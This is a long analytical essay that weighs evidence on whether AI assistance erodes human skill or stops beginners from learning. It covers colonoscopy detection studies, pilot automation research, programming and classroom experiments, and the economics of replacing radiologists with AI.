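In UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, the gastroenterologist Shazia Siddique concludes that the best performers declined the most. That may be true, but clinics with unusually good results in one three-month period tend to have more ordinary results in the next, even if nothing else changes. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, called regression to the mean. A few doctors also account for much of the fall. The rate for the five women in the study fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men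 fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. The men's fall could easily be due to chance.

Some critics, including Margondai, Rader and colleagues in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), point to measures that did not change significantly, which they consider hard to reconcile with genuine skill loss. One of these measures, the average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy, fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a drop of about 20% that nearly matches the relative drop in the detection rate. The drop missed statistical significance because the number varies widely between patients, so this result does not count against skill loss.

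The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy, by contrast, hardly changed, from 0.062 before to 0.063 after. The doctors found six cancers before and eight after. Siddique finds this reassuring for patients, and explains that cancers and large polyps are easier to see. If the doctors got worse, it was probably at finding small growths, most of which are less urgent.

A group of Dutch researchers and doctors call the change "skill reallocation" in a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025). They suggest that doctors who can rely on an AI to spot polyps may put more effort into exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. This is possible, but the Polish study did not measure whether the doctors improved at anything else. In a reply to this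 letter and other critics, Budzyń and two co-authors described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

### Colonoscopy in Norway

A larger study in Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Six were experienced, with more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000.

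The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Norway's national register uses this measure because it doesn't require a laboratory to confirm that a polyp is an adenoma.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio, after against before (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |
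| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

The experienced doctors' rate therefore hardly changed once the AI was gone. Three of the six did worse than before and three did better.

The inexperienced group's detection rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, yet its odds ratio is close to 1. Most of the rise came from a change in who performed the colonoscopies. The three doctors who had found the fewest polyps in the first phase did 299 of that phase's 678 colonoscopies, but only 56 of 476 in the last. If every doctor's detection rate had stayed the same, this change alone would have raised the group's rate to 35.8%. The odds ratio comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between doctors, so it largely removes this effect. What trainees learn with AI is a separate question, because their skill is still developing.

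The Norwegian study is only weak evidence that experts keep their skills when they come to depend on a tool. The experienced doctors did not find more polyps even with the AI on. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been reluctant to use it, and report that doctors found its sound signal disturbing. Doctors who paid little attention to the AI would have had little reason to change how they searched, and so little opportunity to lose skill.

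### Can both results be right?

The Polish and Norwegian confidence intervals overlap between 0.76 and 0.89. If the true odds ratio were 0.8 in both countries, AI would reduce a detection rate of 28% to about 24%, a smaller loss than the Polish study estimated but still enough to matter to patients. But each interval excludes the other study's best estimate. If the true effects were the same, chance would produce a gap this large about 7% of the time, by a rough calculation, so the studies disagree somewhat but do not clearly contradict each other.

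Another difference is that the Polish rate included adenomas of any size, while the Norwegian rate left out polyps smaller than 5 millimetres. If doctors who use AI mainly become worse at spotting tiny growths, the Norwegian study could have missed the decline. That decline would matter less, though, because tiny growths are less likely to be dangerous.

The most important difference between the studies may be timing. When researchers measured the Polish doctors' unassisted work, the doctors were still using AI on other days. In Norway, researchers measured the experienced doctors after removing the AI altogether, and the average colonoscopy in the last phase took place about four months after the average one with AI. Pedersen and colleagues, including Yuichi Mori, who also coauthored the Polish study, reconcile the results by suggesting that any harm may disappear once doctors stop using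 the tool.

On this view, the Polish doctors could still find adenomas but had stopped searching as hard. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which people detected fewer cancers on mammograms when they expected help from a computer. Such a change in attention could begin and end quickly, whereas rebuilding a lost skill would take practice.

The difference between a lasting loss of skill and a passing lapse in attention doesn't matter to a patient whose doctor misses an adenoma on a day without AI. It matters more to an employer choosing a remedy, and to Doctorow's argument that supervisors become steadily less able to do the work, which would be hard to reverse. A passing lapse is closer to automation complacency, which affects people while they use a machine. But the Norwegian doctors had months without AI in which they could have recovered, and a worker who uses it every day may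 never get such a break.

### Three years of colonoscopy in Japan

A three-year study of doctors who kept using AI found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed a single Japanese centre from January 2021 to December 2023. The centre installed AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms. After matching patients on their recorded characteristics, the researchers analysed 4,712 colonoscopies, half with AI and half without. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 doctors performed the colonoscopies.

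The researchers kept a running tally of successes and failures to see how detection changed over time. Doctors whose detection rate was at least 25% before AI was introduced continued to improve in colonoscopies done without AI, while those who started below 25% showed no significant change.

Like the Polish doctors, they alternated between working with and without AI. If alternating were enough to cause a lasting loss of skill, the loss should have been visible over three years. But the study had no group of doctors who never used AI, and doctors may improve over that time anyway, which could hide a small loss. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls it reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the AI system.

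Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, pointed out that the colonoscopies done without AI had found more of the most serious growths, with 31 invasive cancers compared to 16 in the equally large group with AI. They suggested that the AI may distract doctors with trivial polyps.

The Japanese team's *Reply to Henry and East* argues that the numbers were small and that the cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across, so doctors would probably have seen them with or without AI. The team thought an unmeasured difference between the two groups of patients was a more likely explanation. This is a reasonable defence of the AI, but it weakens the study's evidence about skill. If the matching left one group with nearly twice as many cancers, the patients may also have differed in ways that affected the detection rate.

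Two 2026 reviews treat the question as unsettled. Margondai and colleagues call the Polish result a "contested first signal". *Augmentation or erosion?* also classes it as a signal, its label for findings that rest on a single study or a design open to other explanations. The review's conclusion on unassisted skill relies on the Polish study and does not weigh the Norwegian or Japanese results, which make a large and lasting loss less likely.

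### How AI changes where doctors look

Doctors' eye movements might show whether AI makes them search less. In *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time*, Troya, Fitting and colleagues (2022) found that people's eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when an AI was marking polyps. The AI detected polyps faster than people did, but people did not react any faster with its help, and they mistook normal tissue for polyps more often.

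Troya and colleagues showed 29 video clips to 21 people with different levels of experience, who each watched every clip with and without the AI. This design measures the AI's immediate effect well because the same people viewed the same bowel footage in both conditions. The viewers also didn't have to steer the instrument, which takes up part of a doctor's attention in a real examination.

One interpretation is that the viewers were waiting for the AI's marks instead of searching for themselves, which Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, in a letter about the Polish study, described as looking for AI markings rather than polyps. Other gaze research only partly supports this interpretation. *Eye tracking technology in endoscopy*, a review, reports that doctors who look more at the edges of the image tend to find more polyps, so a narrower search could be harmful. But *Eye movement patterns associated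 with colorectal adenoma detection* found that doctors with slower eye movements found more adenomas, since a doctor can miss a small growth when their gaze jumps over it. Viewers whose eyes travel less may therefore be searching less or looking more carefully.

The experiment also cannot show skill loss. The viewers' eyes moved differently while the AI was on, but the researchers did not follow them for months to see whether the change persisted when the AI was off. Troya and colleagues mention deskilling only as a possible consequence.

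### Hand-flying and thinking skills in pilots

A doctor who uses AI during a colonoscopy still steers the camera and examines the bowel. Doctorow's premise is about people who check work without doing it. Airline pilots are closer to that, because for most of a flight they enter a route into a computer and watch the automation follow it.

The best comparison of what happens to experienced workers' different skills is a NASA study, *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014). It tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying, most of it in aircraft with navigation computers. The researchers had them fly with different amounts of automation and chose an airport that was unfamiliar to most of them.

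The pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact. While approaching the airport area, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude in 5 of 48 cases when they flew with neither the autopilot nor the display that tells them how to steer, and in 1 of 48 cases with the autopilot on. The difference was not statistically significant. Their speed control was weaker during the busy moments when they had to abandon a landing. They missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one of the two hand-flown conditions and 2 of 32 in the other.

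Casner and colleagues report that the pilots had more frequent and serious problems with the mental tasks that automation usually handles than with hand-flying. In one test, the pilots navigated with older radio equipment instead of the flight computer, so they had to keep track of their position and decide what to do at each point on the route. They missed 5 of 32 altitude assignments, by an average of nearly 4,700 feet. In another test, the researchers secretly disabled the system that warns of faulty instruments, and the pilots had to notice the faults themselves.

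The pilots' minds also wandered more when they used automation. About every two minutes, the researchers asked them what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, 20% of their thoughts had nothing to do with the flight, compared with 7% when they flew with neither the autopilot nor the steering display. Pilots whose minds wandered more while they used automation tended to do worse on the thinking tasks. This suggests that people who actively follow what the machine is doing may keep more of their skill, but it could also mean that less able pilots pay less attention.

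The study had no earlier results for the same pilots and no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation, so it can show that the pilots were worse at some tasks than at others, but not how much of any skill they had lost. The navigation task also tested them on equipment that all of them had trained on but none still practised with.

An older experiment fills part of this gap. Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 study by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, who trained people to fly by instruments, stopped them from flying for four months and tested them again. Their control of the aircraft held up well, but they had become much worse at remembering procedures and keeping track of their position. Testing the same people before and after the break gives stronger evidence that these skills fade. However, they had stopped flying completely rather than watching a machine do it.

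Both results partly contradict Bainbridge's expectation that an operator's physical control would become clumsy after a long period of watching. Pilots' well-learned hand skills lasted better than their ability to keep track of the flight and diagnose faults. This matters for AI because supervising it rarely requires manual skill. A programmer checking an AI's code, or a lawyer checking a contract it drafted, needs to understand the whole and notice what is wrong, which is more like the work the pilots found difficult.

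### Evidence from offices

Researchers have rarely tested whether office workers lose such skills. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known case, an accounting firm that had relied for years on software to account for fixed assets, such as machinery and buildings. When the firm stopped using the software, staff found they no longer understood how to do the work themselves. The loss had caused no visible problem until then because the software had kept producing the figures.

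The case fits Doctorow's premise better than colonoscopy does, because the accountants had handed over the whole task. But the evidence is what people reported about one firm, with no tests of the accountants' skills from before the software arrived. A firm can also lose knowledge because experienced staff leave and their replacements have only ever used the software, in which case the replacements' problem would be never-skilling.

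Studies of generative AI in offices rely even more heavily on what workers say. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by Lee and others, in which 319 knowledge workers described 936 occasions when they had used generative AI. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking. The survey covers how people believe they work while using AI, but not how well they can work without it. Someone who thinks less about a routine email may still be able to write one unaided. Margondai and colleagues found a similar gap in the evidence on software engineering, which consists of industry usage data and programmers' reports.

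Another 2025 study, by Gerlich, found that people who used AI tools more did worse on measures of critical thinking. This is a correlation, so AI may weaken critical thinking, or people who find critical thinking difficult may use AI more. Dahmani and Bohbot reported in 2020 that habitual users of satellite navigation had worse spatial memory and a steeper decline over three years. Tracking change over time comes closer to testing for skill loss, although people who were already losing their sense of direction may have relied more on the device.

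Margondai and colleagues contrast these findings with a meta-analysis of 57 studies covering more than 400,000 older adults, in which people who used digital technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. This is some evidence against a general decline in mental ability, but little evidence about skill at a particular job, since an accountant could keep an excellent memory and still forget how to calculate depreciation.

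Workers' reports of how much they practise can't replace a test of their skills either. Only two of Casner's 16 pilots said they ever flew with all the automation off to keep their skills sharp. Most of the pilots' hand-flying was still sound in the simulator, although their answers suggested it would be poor.

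## Do beginners still learn when AI helps them?

A beginner accountant who joins a firm after software has taken over its depreciation schedules may never learn to prepare them. This risk is called never-skilling, to distinguish it from losing a skill one already has. Doctorow's fourth premise is about experts who get out of practice, but beginners matter to it too, because they will have to take over the checking when the experts retire.

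Never-skilling is easy to overlook because beginners nearly always improve. If a trainee's unassisted test score rises from 30% to 50% during a course with AI, while similar trainees without AI reach 60%, the trainee has improved but missed a third of the progress they could have made.

Experienced workers can also be beginners. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out that a clinician with long general experience may know little about a particular condition. It also describes "mis-skilling", in which someone learns a faulty method by copying a machine's errors. That person would also score poorly on a test taken without AI, so a low score does not always mean that a beginner learned nothing.

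### Why practice matters

Richardson, Varlet and colleagues argue in *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) that people acquire a skill by attempting, failing and revising, and that looking at finished work is no substitute. A novice programmer whose program crashes reads the error message, guesses at the cause, changes a line and runs it again. Each wrong guess corrects part of the programmer's understanding of how the code works. If an AI assistant writes working code from the start, the novice has no crash to learn from, and if it fixes the crash, the novice sees the solution without having looked for the cause.

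But a novice who is stuck may learn nothing for an hour, and a good explanation could help them continue. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, built an economic model that includes both effects. In the model, a student divides effort between reading about a topic and writing an essay on it. An AI that explains things helps the student learn more from each minute of reading, which gives them a reason to read more. An AI that writes the essay removes one reward for effort, because the student's own work no longer improves what they hand in. The student then reads and writes less, and benefits less from the explanations. AI can therefore raise or lower learning, depending on which effect is larger.

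### Programmers learning a new library

The experiment most relevant to supervising AI is in Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a package of ready-made Python code for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. They randomly gave half the programmers a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a full solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and was told to finish as fast as they could, then took a 14-question quiz without AI.

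Programmers who had used the AI scored 4.15 points lower on average, out of 27. The paper reports this as a 17% difference, although 4.15 is about 15% of 27. A gap that large, about 0.74 standard deviations, would be unlikely to arise by chance (*p* = 0.010). The AI did not make people significantly faster overall, but all 26 who had it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time.

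The gap was largest on questions about debugging (finding and diagnosing errors). Programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to resolve them on their own, which probably explains their advantage. This advantage matters because debugging is the skill people most need when they review AI-written code.

Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings of the AI users and sorted nearly all of them into six groups:

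| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly debug or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
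| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

Weighted by size, these groups average about 51%, so the programmers without AI must have averaged about two thirds. Those who asked only conceptual questions therefore seem to have learned about as much as people who had no AI, but not more. The 86% comes from two people. Participants also chose how to use the assistant, and those who learn quickly or find the subject interesting may be more likely to ask for explanations.

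The study's participants were new to Trio but already knew how to program, and more than half had at least seven years of coding experience. At every level of experience, participants with AI scored lower than those without it. Both researchers worked with Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools, so the result ran against the company's commercial interest.

### When the AI disappears partway through

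*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three larger randomised online experiments with 1,222 American adults. Participants worked through fraction problems or reading-comprehension questions. Some had an assistant based on GPT-5 that had been given the answers, and they could type "answer?" to get the solution. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three final problems. Participants could skip a problem without penalty, and the researchers used skipping as a measure of giving up.

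| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but weak participants in the group with AI could meet that threshold by asking the AI. These exclusions and those for failing an attention check removed 43 of 163 people from the group without AI and 6 of 191 from the group with it. The second experiment fixed this with a pretest that everyone took without AI, and the gap in correct answers shrank from 17 percentage points to 6.

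The evidence on persistence is weaker than the evidence on correct answers. In the second and largest experiment, the difference in skipping could easily be due to chance. Participants also received a flat payment, so skipping did not reduce their pay. A student facing an exam or a worker with a deadline may be less willing to give up.

Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers make unaided work feel slower than it should, and that people who never struggle do not find out what they can do. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiments did not test them directly.

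In the second experiment, people who said they had used the AI mainly for answers solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had used it for hints or clarification and 77% for the group without AI. People who had the AI but said they never used it solved 89%, even though they had practised without help, just like the group without AI. This is most likely because stronger or more motivated people chose not to use it. The same kind of self-selection could explain part of the gap between people who wanted answers and people who wanted hints.

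### School mathematics in Turkey

Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly deciding which kind of AI each student gets. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues did this in a large Turkish high school for *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024). According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms took part in four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023. One group practised with textbooks and notes. Another used GPT Base, which resembled ordinary ChatGPT. A third used GPT Tutor, which drew on material from teachers and gave hints instead of answers.

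KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that students who practised with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more problems correctly than students who practised without AI, but scored 17% worse on a later test taken without the chatbot. Students who practised with a tutor version solved 127% more problems correctly, but their test scores were about the same as those of students who practised without AI.

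Bastani and colleagues concluded that students had used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch". The tutor version prevented most of the harm, but although it more than doubled students' success in practice, it did not improve their test results. A teacher who saw only the practice work would have thought that both groups were learning much faster. The tutor version both withheld answers and used the teachers' material, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

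The better-known essay-writing study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology adds little to this. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 54 people who wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither, and found the weakest connectivity between brain regions in the ChatGPT group. Only 18 people returned for the final session, in which participants swapped conditions, and Liu and colleagues class the study among those limited by small samples. One would also expect lower brain activity while a tool is doing some of the work, and this does not show that the writers had learned less or would write worse without the tool.

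### Customer-support agents during AI outages

The best evidence that beginners can learn from AI at work comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), which studied 5,172 customer-support agents as their employer gradually introduced an assistant that suggested replies. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved in speed and quality, while the most skilled agents gained little speed and the quality of their work fell slightly.

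Those figures measure work done with the AI on, so they cannot show whether agents learned. But during software outages, when agents had to work without suggestions, those who had been using the AI were still more productive than before they had it. They had apparently learned from the suggestions, picking up things like good questions to ask a customer or solutions to common problems.

Outages are a useful test because they show how agents do real work without assistance. They are less conclusive about never-skilling, because support agents improve with experience anyway, and an agent who remembers yesterday's suggestions may do well during a short outage without understanding why they worked. The relevant comparison is with equally experienced agents who learned the job entirely without AI.

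When Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023, less experienced programmers worked faster and wrote better code, according to a study of 36,000 users of the code-hosting site GitHub summarised in *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025). They could evidently still work without ChatGPT, but it had been public for only a few months. The finding may reflect how much time novices were spending on a weak early tool, and it cannot show how much they had learned from using it.

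*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a randomised experiment on Alibaba's shopping platform, also found that the lowest-rated support agents gained most from AI suggestions, while customers gave the highest-rated agents lower ratings than before. It left long-term learning to future research. Gains made with AI may disappear without it. Shen and Tamkin cite a study by Wiles and others in which AI worked like an "exoskeleton". It enabled consultants with no technical background to do data science, but the ability did not last once the AI was gone.

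### Colonoscopy trainees in Poland

Colonoscopy trainees who learn with AI may find more growths when they later work without it. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared six doctors in Kraków, three who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it. They examined each doctor's first 1,000 colonoscopies after training, all done without AI.

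The doctors who had trained with AI found at least one adenoma in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. They found sessile polyps, which lie flat against the bowel wall and are easy to miss, in 12.5% of patients, compared with 7.1%. They also inspected the bowel for about nine minutes, compared with eight, although inspection times were missing for 38% of patients. Orzeszko and colleagues think frequent alerts during training had taught these doctors to look more thoroughly.

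The study is smaller than its 6,000 patients suggest, because only six doctors were trained, and they weren't randomly assigned to a method. Its narrow confidence intervals were calculated as if each patient were independent evidence, but one careful doctor could raise a group's rate by several points. Six people can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, so even if all three AI-trained doctors had outperformed all three of the others, a complete split in one direction or the other would happen by chance one time in ten.

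The result is therefore more a reason to run a proper trial than proof that AI makes better trainees. The less experienced doctors in the Norwegian study showed no clear gain or loss once the AI was gone. Monnerat's *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education*, a comment on a 2026 article about never-skilling in medicine, notes that direct causal evidence on clinical trainees is still lacking.

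### Students who learned more with AI

Randomised trials in education provide stronger evidence of benefits. Kestin and colleagues (2025) built an AI tutor for an undergraduate physics course and had students alternate between it and active-learning classes, where they solve and discuss problems instead of listening to a lecture. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) describes the result as higher immediate learning gains with the tutor. Active learning is a demanding comparison, but the researchers designed the tutor for teaching and tested students right after the lessons.

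Trials in school mathematics have the same limit. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people practised with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no help. Scores rose by 17% with ChatGPT's hints and by less than 2% with no help. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports immediate successes in British classrooms, but its researchers say only a study lasting months could show whether the gains persist.

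Contractor and Reyes tested ordinary ChatGPT, so their result is harder to attribute to careful design of the AI tool. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on the topic. Students in a randomly chosen half of the classrooms could use AI. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, these students scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later the advantage was 3.9 points, just short of conventional statistical significance (*p* = 0.068).

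Some of the gain on the first test probably came from cheating. Students with access to AI broke the rules of that test more often, which could account for about a fifth of their advantage. Nobody broke the rules on the second test.

The averages again don't show how differently students used the AI. Those who had it do the work handed in essays rated 1.5 standard deviations higher than those of students without AI. A week later, when they wrote unaided, the advantage was gone. This group probably had fewer than ten people, but the pattern matches that in the Turkish school, where students did better work with AI but did not learn more.

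Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues tested whether law students who used AI to synthesise legal materials would struggle to apply the rules later without it. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* reports that these students did better, because the AI had helped them understand the rules. Minnesota Law Magazine's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* (2026) cautions that the tasks were more structured than much legal work.

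### Why the results differ

Contractor and Reyes combined 14 earlier experiments and found that AI modestly improved learning, by 0.19 standard deviations on average (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). Many of those experiments used AI adapted for teaching, so the average is a poor guide to how much beginners learn when they use an ordinary chatbot at work.

Whether the AI gives answers or hints explains some of the variation. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments in which learners had the same AI, but some were randomly steered towards using it as a tutor, for example by making it withhold answers or by requiring them to take notes. Test scores rose in four, by between 0.13 and 0.78 standard deviations. In the other two, students learned no more from a specially structured tutor than from ChatGPT, and written guidance stopped students from pasting in questions but didn't improve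 their exam results. The gains are relative to other AI users. In the Turkish school, hints only brought students back to the level of those without AI.

Whether learners still perform the task they need to learn may be a better predictor of learning. A colonoscopy trainee steers the camera and examines the bowel while the AI adds marks. A support agent reads each suggestion, decides whether to send it and sees how the customer reacts. However, a programmer who pastes in a finished solution has done none of the programming. This would also explain why ordinary ChatGPT helped the Middlebury students, most of whom used it to explain concepts before a test on those concepts.

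Learners' goals probably matter too. The Middlebury researchers told students that their main task was to learn, and gave them lottery tickets for correct answers. Students with AI spent as long on the assignment as the others, but moved some of their time from writing to reading. Shen and Tamkin paid programmers a flat fee and told them to finish quickly. Other studies suggest that people learn less when they use AI to stop earlier. Strömberg and colleagues, cited by Contractor and Reyes, found that the exam losses of Chinese secondary students who used AI were concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest. AI users who spent as long on homework as other students scored just as well. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), an analysis of records from a commercial mathematics platform, also links AI to less study time and less knowledge.

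Studies of productivity often have more encouraging results than studies of learning because the learning studies test people without AI. This cannot explain why Shen and Tamkin's result differs from Contractor and Reyes's, because both tested people without AI.

The length of the study also doesn't fully explain the results. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pooled many studies of university students, found no significant difference between shorter and longer studies. But even a course of a few months is short compared with a career. Evidence on what people retain is mixed too. The Middlebury students kept some of their gain for a week, but a 2025 experiment by André Barcaui, cited by Liu and colleagues, found a lasting deficit after undergraduates used AI for coursework.

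### From an hour to a career

None of these studies randomly assigned new workers to learn a job with or without AI, followed them for several years and then tested both groups unaided. Records of real learners cover longer periods but make it harder to identify a cause. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found that newer cohorts of trainees in an elite skill practised differently from earlier ones, in a way consistent with AI use, but could not establish that AI was responsible.

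A small loss in one session could have very different consequences over time. Suppose that a beginner with AI learns 75% as much at each of five stages of training as one without it. If the stages are independent, the beginner ends up with 75% of the skill. If each stage depends entirely on the one before, the shortfall compounds:

$$0.75^5 \approx 0.24$$

The beginner then has only about a quarter of the skill. The gap could also close if problems at work eventually force the beginner to learn what they missed. These numbers are invented, and the experiments cannot show which case is closest to real training. A programmer who learns one library badly can probably still learn the next one well, but one who never learns to diagnose errors may have trouble with every library.

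Beginners at work may also find it harder than experts to learn from AI. In a trial by Autor and colleagues (2026), cited by Contractor and Reyes, an AI drafting assistant improved the later unassisted work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Senior lawyers may know enough to notice why the AI's draft is better than their own. If so, experience with AI adds to senior lawyers' skill but would not replace the early training that built it.

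The assistants in these experiments mostly answered questions in a chat window, but coding agents can now write, run and correct a whole program. Shen and Tamkin expect users to learn even less with agents, because they no longer have to think through a series of questions. Agents can explain their work, but a beginner has to ask for the explanation and take the time to read it.

In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, programmers who had the AI write all the code took 19.5 minutes, while those who also asked questions about the code afterward took 24. The second group was tiny, but if the difference is typical, learning from the AI's work takes about a quarter longer than just accepting it. Students can usually spare the extra time, but a new employee with a quota may not be able to without risking their job.

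## Would employers choose this arrangement?

Doctorow's first premise is that employers buy AI to cut labour costs. But an employer with no other aim still has to pay for the software and its mistakes, and needs people who will accept the jobs that remain. Doctorow's main example is a radiology department, where salaries are high and a missed tumour can kill. Ten years ago, people predicted that AI would end radiology as a profession, so the field's recent history shows how far employers have gone in using AI to cut labour costs.

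### The sales pitch

In his December 2025 lecture, Doctorow imagines an AI salesman proposing that the head of a hospital group dismiss nine in ten radiologists. This would save $20 million a year, which the hospital and the AI company would split equally. The remaining radiologists would approve the AI's diagnoses very quickly and sign them, so any tumour the AI missed would be their fault.

In the Democracy Now! interview, Doctorow gave a smaller version, with ten radiologists who together cost $3 million a year and each review 100 X-rays a day. If one radiologist had to approve all 1,000, an eight-hour day without breaks would allow about 29 seconds per X-ray, a tenth of the time each had before. His figures understate the temptation for employers, because they imply salaries of $300,000. American radiologists earned $571,000 on average in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A decade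 after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, a July 2026 Fortune article.

The salesman does not mention the cost of errors. With that included, the hospital's position is:

$$\text{gain} = \text{wages saved} - \text{AI fee} - \text{cost of extra errors}$$

On Doctorow's figures, the hospital saves money only if the extra errors cost it less than $10 million a year. Having a radiologist sign off does not remove that cost, because the hospital, as the employer, would usually still be liable. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* attributes roughly a third of all American malpractice payouts to diagnostic error.

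By April 2026 a real hospital executive had made a similar case. He was Mitchell Katz, who runs NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States. Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace* reports that he saw a chance to save money on radiologists, who have become more expensive as demand for imaging rises. *Radiologists Respond to CEO Claim of AI Replacing Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) quotes him as saying that "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment", provided hospitals took on the regulatory challenge. Jack Brunner, radiology director for Los Angeles County's health department, called the idea unrealistic and unhelpful, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology chief fires back over claim AI could replace radiologists*.

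Katz's remark supports Doctorow's premise about employers' motives. But Katz was waiting for the rules to change, so he seems to have meant AI that reads some images alone, which would leave nobody to take responsibility for its errors.

### Are the valuable uses also the dangerous ones?

Doctorow also has a general reason to expect this pitch. *What Kind of Bubble is AI?* (Doctorow, 2023) sorts uses of AI by how much customers will pay and how much harm an error would do. Illustrating a role-playing game is harmless but brings in little money. Radiology, hiring and self-driving cars are worth far more, but people get hurt when the machine is wrong. Doctorow could think of no use that was both low-stakes and lucrative. Using AI safely in high-stakes work requires a person to spend as long on each case as before, which makes the work better but more expensive. Companies buy AI to make work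 cheaper, so he expects them to skimp on the checking.

His evidence was Cruise, a self-driving taxi company that had just been forced to withdraw its cars from San Francisco. For each car, it had replaced one driver with 1.5 better-paid supervisors. But *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) describes how Waymo's cars now carry passengers with no driver, crash less often than human drivers do, and contact a remote specialist only in ambiguous situations. A dangerous use can therefore pay for itself if errors become rare enough.

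Programming is another exception, because automated tests make many dangerous bugs cheap to catch.

American radiology adopted a computerized second opinion that made it more expensive, because somebody else paid the difference. From 2001 Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, paid radiologists $7 extra for each screening mammogram they read with an early form of computer-aided detection. By 2010 they were using it on about 74% of the country's mammograms. According to Works in Progress, a study of 43 clinics found that those with the software did 20% more biopsies without finding more cancer, and Medicare ended the extra payment in 2018. Employers' choices therefore depend partly on what insurers and governments will pay for.

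### Ten years of predictions about radiologists

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years, or ten at most. Hinton later clarified that he had meant only the analysis of images. Over the following decade the number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10%, according to Christoph Herpfer, an economist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed. There were 7,469 open job postings in May 2026, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. Hospitals offered a record 1,208 training positions in 2025.

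Average pay rose 9% in 2025. An earlier figure of $520,000 was 48% above the 2015 average, though general inflation accounts for much of that increase.

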